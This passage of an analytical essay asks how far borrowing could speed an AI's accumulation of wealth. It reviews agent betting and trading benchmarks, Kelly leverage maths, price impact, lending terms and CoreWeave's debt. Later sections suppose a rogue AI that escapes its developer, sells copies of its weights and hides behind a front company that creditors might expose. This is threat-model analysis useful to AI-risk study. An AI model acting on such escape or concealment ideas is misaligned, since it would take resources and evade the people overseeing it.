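| The experimenters set it at $70 | 2% |
| The model picks it once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model picks it every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks it every round, up to $100 | 80% |

The important change was letting the model choose again after each result. With a constant stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss, and in a related comparison it often declined to play at all. Some of the gap therefore comes from whether the model kept playing rather than how much it staked.

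Setting a profit target had a similar effect. In a second game, which offered a safe exit and three losing gambles, models that set their own target went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% for the others. The models with targets also raised them during nearly half of their games, responding to success by aiming higher instead of stopping.

The models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were mostly small and are now old, and the money was imaginary. More capable models sometimes did better in *KellyBench*. One Claude Opus 4.6 run cut its stakes from 25% of Kelly to 15% after repeated losses, which is sensible if the losses suggest a smaller edge than expected. In the slot-machine study, telling a model to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and variable bets, so instructions can reduce the problem.

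### Plans that agents did not carry out

Nearly every model in *KellyBench* discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many sized their bets another way. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it for a bet. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly, but its betting program never called it because of the agent's repeated formatting errors. The agent then accidentally staked about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on one match between Burnley and Luton, and lost.

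The agents also made errors unrelated to money. In 13 runs the agent failed to use the betting tools correctly, and in eight it declared the season finished while matches remained. One Kimi run made that declaration 39 times. GLM-5 wrote three documents that correctly explained why its forecasts were wrong, but it never changed the forecasts.

In its only profitable run, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistakenly calculated every stake as if its bankroll were still £200, so its bets did not grow with its winnings. This prevented the compounding that Kelly staking is meant to produce, but it also limited the amount at risk.

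AI agents in markets often traded too frequently. In Alpha Arena's first season, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and Claude made 38, according to Benzinga. In one contest of the next round, Qwen traded 1,418 times in two weeks, while Grok 4.20, which had the best result, traded 158 times. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said in a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor that the models mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. Trading less doesn't guarantee a profit, since Claude still lost about a third of its money in the first season.

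In the DXRG data, about 43% of positions were ahead by at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. To estimate roughly how much better execution would help, Barton and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the platform had automatically closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result would have improved by 0.39% of the position's value, and about 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations.

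Even so, none of the 16 exit rules tested made a profit. The best lost about 0.1% per position, with a margin of error that includes zero. Better execution would therefore have removed much of the loss without creating an edge. Automatic exits can also fail. During one 48-hour period, a technical limit on the platform left 24 of 35 new positions without the agents' planned protective orders.

### Results for newer models

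Newer models have since replaced nearly all the models in these tests. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results from any of the tests for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Nof1 has announced a second full season of Alpha Arena that will let models search the web and think for longer, but Sina reported in late November that it had not started.

The newest model with a result is Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, DXRG replayed 416 situations that its trading agents had faced and asked Claude Fable 5 and two other models what they would do. DXRG scored each choice by the gap between it and the best one available. The three models' average gaps were between 2.63% and 2.64%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

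When DXRG asked each model to choose a trade three times in the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its answer in 35% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% for the two Qwen models. But Claude's choices were no more profitable, and it cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7 Plus.

That test covered quick decisions based on information that DXRG had selected. The models could not gather data, build forecasting software or improve it over several months, the tasks where a more capable model would have the best chance of finding an edge. In *KellyBench*, the two strongest models already avoided bankruptcy in every run. Their successors may make fewer mistakes in execution, but they would also need to forecast better than the bookmakers to profit, and no public result shows whether they can.

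Public results may leave out successful agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argued on his personal blog, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, that the public will not hear about profitable AI trading strategies for a while because the profits are worth more than publicity. The successes that are published may be overstated. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents in real or simulated markets and found that only 47 reported explicit trading costs. In the other 33, an apparent edge might disappear after trading costs.

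## How much faster an AI could grow by borrowing

Most of the AI agents tested so far had no edge, so borrowing would only have increased their losses. If a later AI finds a lasting edge and can borrow at or below the risk-free rate, the Kelly formula gives the most that borrowing can add to its growth.

With no debt, growth above the risk-free rate is (μ − r) − σ²/2. The edge, μ − r, equals σ² × L*, so this is the same as σ² × (L* − 1/2). At the Kelly leverage, growth above the risk-free rate is S²/2, or σ² × (L*)²/2. Dividing the leveraged growth by the unleveraged growth gives

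**speed-up = (Kelly leverage)²/(2 × Kelly leverage − 1)**

| Kelly leverage | Speed-up at full Kelly | Speed-up at half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 7.7 |

Borrowing does not speed up growth for an investment with a Kelly leverage of 1. When the Kelly leverage is high, borrowing up to it multiplies the growth rate by roughly half that leverage. Borrowing therefore helps most when the edge is large relative to the variance, as with a strategy that earns steady profits.

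Three strategies that each have a Sharpe ratio of 2, with volatilities of 10%, 40% and 200%, would grow equally fast at full Kelly. Borrowing to reach that rate multiplies excess growth by 10.3 for the 10% strategy and by 2.8 for the 40% strategy, while the 200% strategy reaches it without debt.

### From $10,000 to $1 billion

Turning $10,000 into $1 billion means multiplying it by 100,000, which adds 11.5 to the natural logarithm of wealth. Dividing 11.5 by the growth rate gives the typical time needed. The next table assumes a risk-free rate of 4%, loans at that rate and smooth prices. It also assumes the edge never shrinks, so the times are illustrations rather than forecasts.

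| Investment | Leverage | Growth rate | Years to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0 | 4.0% | 288 |
| Stock index from the earlier example | 1 | 7.7% | 149 |
| Stock index | 1.95 (Kelly) | 8.9% | 130 |
| Strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and 10% volatility | 1 | 23.5% | 49 |
| The same strategy | 2 | 42% | 27 |
| The same strategy | 10 (half Kelly) | 154% | 7.5 |
| The same strategy | 20 (Kelly) | 204% | 5.6 |
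| The same strategy | 40 (twice Kelly) | 4.0% | 288 |

An AI that can only match the stock market saves 19 years out of 149 by borrowing. An AI with a Sharpe ratio of 2, roughly what the Medallion fund achieved, could save more than 40 years out of 49, but only with leverage far above what an ordinary stock account allows.

Going from half Kelly to full Kelly saves less than two years and adds a lot of risk. With this strategy, the average wait for a 50% drawdown is about 13 months at half Kelly and eight weeks at full Kelly. After 5.6 years at full Kelly, the AI has about a one-in-six chance of holding less than $9 million instead of $1 billion. After 7.5 years at half Kelly, it has the same chance of holding less than $65 million. Sudden price jumps would make both cases worse.

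### How size wears away an edge

A trader who buys a large amount of an asset pushes its price up and so pays more for later purchases. Under a widely used rule, this extra cost per unit rises with the square root of the amount traded, so a trade four times as large has eight times the total extra cost.

Singha, Aguilera-Toste and Lahiri (2025), in *Forecast-to-Fill*, add this cost to the Kelly growth formula:

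**g(L) = μL − σ²L²/2 − nkL − γ(nL)^(3/2)**

Here μ and σ are the strategy's daily edge and volatility, and n is the number of times a day the trader buys and sells the whole position. Each round trip costs k in fees and spreads, and γ measures how strongly the trades move the price. Growth peaks where

**σ²L + (3/2)γn^(3/2)√L = μ − nk**

Fees reduce the edge, and if they exceed it, the best position is zero. Price impact lowers the best leverage further. Singha and colleagues keep γ fixed, but under the square-root rule, γ rises as a trader's wealth grows. At the same leverage, a trader with 100 times as much equity has a γ ten times as large.

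To see how this changes the times calculated earlier, consider the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 again. Suppose price impact removes a tenth of the 20-point edge when the position reaches $10 million, half of it at $250 million and all of it at $1 billion. Suppose also that the trader always chooses the leverage that gives the fastest growth.

| Stage | Years with no borrowing | Years with the best leverage | Best leverage at the start and end |
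|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $10 million | 30 | 4 | 19.6 to 10.3 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 12 | 5 | 10.3 to 3.2 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 21 | 19 | 3.2 to 0.4 |
| Total | 63 | 28 | |

Borrowing saves about 26 years on the way to $10 million but little more than one year on the last tenfold increase, because by then the trader has more money than the strategy can use. The strategy earns at most about $30 million a year above the risk-free rate, however much is invested. To keep compounding, the AI would have to keep finding new strategies, which lenders cannot supply.

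The $1 billion figure is an assumption, and real limits vary with the market and the strategy. Singha and colleagues estimate that their own strategy for gold futures could manage up to about $1 billion, but they tested it only on past prices, which is weaker evidence than a fund's real record. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) proves more generally that a forecast can be correct and profitable in small amounts, yet the best amount to trade on it is limited once trading costs, funding and risk limits are counted.

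The behaviour of successful funds fits this. Zuckerman's history of Renaissance Technologies puts Medallion's capital at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. It stayed at that level because the fund paid out its profits. If Medallion could have reinvested everything at its average return after fees, $10 billion would have grown to about $139 billion in eight years. Numerai, a hedge fund that uses AI to build its trading signals, manages over $900 million and plans to stop accepting new investors in its main fund at $1 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. Funds often close to protect their returns, though Numerai may have other reasons.

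### When the edge disappears altogether

A strategy can also stop working for reasons unrelated to its owner's size. Trend-following, for example, means buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (Kurth, Eisler and colleagues, 2026) studied it in about 100 futures markets. The fastest version's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.84 in 1995–2009 to 0.12 in 2009–2025, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

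A fall in the Sharpe ratio from 0.84 to 0.12 would ruin the plans of a borrower who relied on the old figure. At full Kelly, a ratio of 0.84 gives excess growth of 35% a year, and $10,000 becomes $1 billion in about 29 years. A ratio of 0.12 gives excess growth of 0.7% a year, and the same gain takes about 244 years. A trader who kept the old leverage would be using seven times the new Kelly leverage, and their capital would grow at about 25 percentage points a year below the risk-free rate.

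Kurth and colleagues attribute the loss of trend-following profits to a change in how other firms trade. High-speed market makers now withdraw their offers when they see predictable buying or selling coming, which in many markets stopped trend-followers' own trades from keeping a trend going. The paper rejects the more obvious explanation, that too much money was chasing the same trend. Money in trend-following funds peaked years after the profits had gone, and the profits did not return when trading became easier after 2018. Price impact would have lowered the Sharpe ratio by only about 0.1, and the strategy fails even in simulations where trading is free.

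Keeping a strategy secret only partly protects it. *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) points out that anyone can see past returns, so rivals can trade away the predictable part without knowing which strategy produced it. An AI with a better forecasting method could look for new edges as the old ones fade. Its growth depends more on how fast it could find them than on how much it could borrow.

Professionals disagree about how hard that search would be for a newcomer. JP Morgan Asset Management believes that AI-assisted coding and rented computing have lowered the barriers, but the fund managers quoted in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* say that building a model was never the hard part. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says his team has 20 years of data that nobody else can buy, collected as it traded and including its own trading costs.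 Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, finds that AI tools are poor at producing new ideas and tend to produce strategies that do well in simulations but add much less in live trading. Both men work for established firms, which benefit if newcomers stay away, and are describing the tools of 2026.

### What lenders would offer a new borrower

The times given so far also depend on finding a lender. The law does not treat an AI system as a person who can own property or sign a loan agreement, so a brokerage account or bank loan would have to be in the name of a company or a human. A new company has no track record, so a lender would probably ask the company's owner for a guarantee.

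Borrowers without a record can still get credit if the lender can seize and sell the collateral at once. Brokers lend against shares for this reason, and crypto exchanges let new customers open positions many times larger than their deposits. Some automated crypto lending services lend without identifying the borrower, but require collateral worth more than the loan. If such a service lends $80 against every $100 of collateral, a borrower can buy more of the same asset, pledge it and borrow again, up to a leverage of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. In return for easy access, the borrower accepts that the lender will sell the collateral quickly if its value falls too far. This kind of credit also helps an AI only if its edge is in an asset that these lenders accept.

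Credit that does not depend on quick sales costs far more. In early December 2026, lenders to CoreWeave, the data-centre company whose shares Situational Awareness owned, were offered a yield of about 7.6% on a loan backed by computer chips and a customer contract. The company's unsecured bonds yielded about 16%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report. An unknown borrower without collateral could hardly expect a better rate than a company with billions of dollars of revenue.

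The next table applies different interest rates to the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2, again with an edge that never shrinks.

| Loan rate | Best leverage | Years to $1 billion | Years if the lender caps leverage at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (the risk-free rate) | 20 | 5.6 | 27 |
| 7.6% | 16.4 | 8.1 | 30 |
| 16% | 8 | 24 | 38 |
| 20% | 4 | 41 | 44 |
| 23% or more | 1 | 49 | 49 |

At 16% interest, even this exceptional strategy takes 24 years instead of 5.6. At 23%, the interest rate equals the strategy's expected return minus its variance, and borrowing no longer helps. The stock index would not be worth buying with a 16% loan, because its expected return is only 9%.

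A successful trader can also raise money from investors, as Situational Awareness did. The trader pays no interest on this money and faces no margin calls on it, and the investors bear the losses. But the investors also keep most of the gains, and they want a track record and a manager they can hold responsible.

### Borrowing to build a business

If an AI earns its money by selling work instead of trading, whether debt would speed up its growth depends on what is limiting that growth. An AI that sells programming, rents computers by the hour and gets paid promptly needs very little capital. A loan will not help it much if it has too few customers, but can bring in revenue at once if customers are waiting and it lacks the computers to serve them.

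Suppose computers earn 30% a year on their price after running costs and loss of value, and a lender finances three-quarters of each purchase at 10% interest. The owner's return on equity is then 30% + (30% − 10%) × 3 = 90% a year. If the owner reinvests everything once a year, $10,000 becomes $1 billion in about 18 years, compared with 44 years without debt. If demand weakens and the computers earn only 5%, the return on equity falls to 5% + (5% − 10%) × 3 = −10%, while an owner without debt would still earn 5%.

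CoreWeave is the largest test of this approach in the AI industry. It borrows to buy AI chips and rents them to companies such as Meta. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Customers had signed contracts for another $132.5 billion, so CoreWeave has more demand than it can yet serve. It plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings this year.

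Debt has let CoreWeave grow much faster than its own money would have allowed, but the company is not yet profitable. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. In the quarter, it earned $207 million from operations but paid $846 million in interest, which left a net loss of $709 million. Some of its equipment may not be earning money yet. Until its assets earn more than the interest on the debt that financed them, further borrowing will make the company larger but lose its owners money.

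CoreWeave borrows partly through separate companies that each hold the chips and contracts for particular customers. In December one of them borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The loan has a good credit rating, although CoreWeave itself has a poor one, because the chips and Meta's payments back it.

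These loans cover 60% to 90% of the equipment's cost, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so the leverage of each purchase is between 2.5 and 10. A new firm run by an AI could in principle borrow in the same way, but it would first have to persuade a customer as reliable as Meta to sign a long contract. It also could not count on keeping each loan's risk separate, since CoreWeave's parent company guarantees most of the loans.

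### How a business loan fails

Loans of this kind have no daily margin call. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), an Austrian news report. An investor who had bought those shares at L = 2 with a 25% maintenance margin would have faced a margin call. CoreWeave kept its chips and raised another loan within weeks.

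Business debt fails for other reasons. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed in May, describes a $3.1 billion loan on which the lenders can declare a default if the borrower misses a payment, breaks a condition of the loan, defaults on certain other debts or has serious trouble with an important customer contract. One condition requires the borrower to have at least $1.35 of cash coming in for every $1 of interest and principal due. A borrower exactly at that limit could lose about 26% of its cash flow and still make its payments, but any loss would break the condition and allow the lenders to declare a default.

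Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026) explains that a customer's duty to pay begins only when CoreWeave delivers. A late data centre can therefore delay the income while the debt remains. Under one of the older loans, the amount CoreWeave must repay does not fall if a customer negotiates a lower price, unless the lenders agree.

A company may also need new loans to repay old ones. In August CoreWeave (2026) announced a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts behind it last about three on average. When those contracts end, CoreWeave will have to renew them or find other customers for chips that are no longer new. The lenders charge 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 3 on the December loan. CoreWeave's total principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion in a single quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That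 is about half the $20 billion to $21 billion in annualized revenue that CoreWeave expects to reach by the end of 2026, as EconoTimes reports in *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). If lenders lost confidence in AI companies when this debt came due, CoreWeave could run out of cash while its customers were still paying.

### Catching up with a much richer rival

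Some accounts of AI risk involve an AI that escapes from its developer and competes with it. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, compare such an AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's size. They calculate that the employee would need 13 years to catch up, even if they grew their money twice as fast as the fund.

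The 13-year figure is correct if the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's, since 13.3 doublings multiply it by 10,000. Earning twice the fund's return is much slower. An employee who made 10% a year while the fund made 5% would need almost 200 years.

To grow at the faster pace, the employee would need a growth rate of about 77% a year if the fund grew like the unleveraged stock index. By the Kelly formula, that takes a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 at full Kelly or 1.4 at half Kelly. Good traders have managed such ratios, but the employee would have to sustain one for 13 years. Over that time the sums traded would grow from $100 million to almost $3 trillion, far more than any known strategy can handle.

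Xu and Shulman use the example to argue that money is the wrong measure. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which other funds would pay for. Similarly, an escaped AI has its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Xu and Shulman estimate that a rival company might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for a copy of a model that cost $1 trillion to train, depending on how much the law and distrust of a rogue AI deter buyers. Selling a copy for even a small fraction of that price would raise more money in a day than decades of leveraged trading, and the AI would have no lender to repay.

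### Where an AI borrower would be stronger or weaker

The strongest argument for large gains from leverage is that an AI could combine many small edges. If it combines n independent strategies that each have a Sharpe ratio of s, the combination has a ratio of s × √n. A hundred strategies with a ratio of 0.2 therefore have a combined ratio of 2, and their combined volatility is low enough that the AI could borrow heavily to invest in them. An AI could search for, test and run that many strategies more easily than a small team of people.

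Even slight correlations between the strategies make growth much slower. If every pair of the hundred strategies has a correlation of 0.05, the combined ratio is 0.82, and $10,000 takes 31 years to become $1 billion at full Kelly, instead of the 5.6 years it takes when the strategies are uncorrelated. Adding more strategies with the same correlation cannot raise the ratio above 0.9.

Copies of one model would be especially prone to this problem. In the earlier illustration, a copy with a $10 million position expects to lose a tenth of its edge to price impact. If ten copies hold the same position, they trade like one investor with $100 million and lose almost a third of their edge. *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026), a study of software that recommends investments, describes the same effect. When every user gets the same list, they all buy the same thinly traded assets, and the method stops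 being profitable at a smaller total investment. The study did not calibrate its trading costs to real markets, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

An AI can also watch its positions all day and reduce them after every small fall, which would avoid many margin calls. This helps less when prices jump overnight, or when many traders try to sell within the same half hour, as in the crypto crash of October 2025.

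Spending from an account slows its growth. A person who holds the stock index and spends 4% of their wealth each year would take about 309 years to turn $10,000 into $1 billion, instead of 149. An AI doesn't have a person's living costs, but if it pays for its own computing, that bill takes a larger share of its wealth when it is poor. At $10 a day, computing costs $3,650 a year, or 36.5% of a $10,000 account. The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 grows by 23.5% a year without debt, so the account would shrink. At L = 2 it grows by 42%, just enough to cover the bill. A poor AI might therefore have to borrow to keep running, at a stage when one bad month could bankrupt it.

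Creditors could also expose an AI that was hiding behind a front company. A bank asks who owns the borrower and what it does with the money, and CoreWeave's lenders can check its cash flow and contracts for years after making the loans. If a borrower defaults, its lenders can seize the collateral and pursue whoever guaranteed the debt. If it goes bankrupt, a court can appoint someone to examine its records.

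Anonymous crypto credit avoids most of this scrutiny because the exchange can sell the position instead of investigating the borrower. An AI that relied on it would give up the slower, more patient lenders whose loans let CoreWeave survive a 40% fall in its share price.
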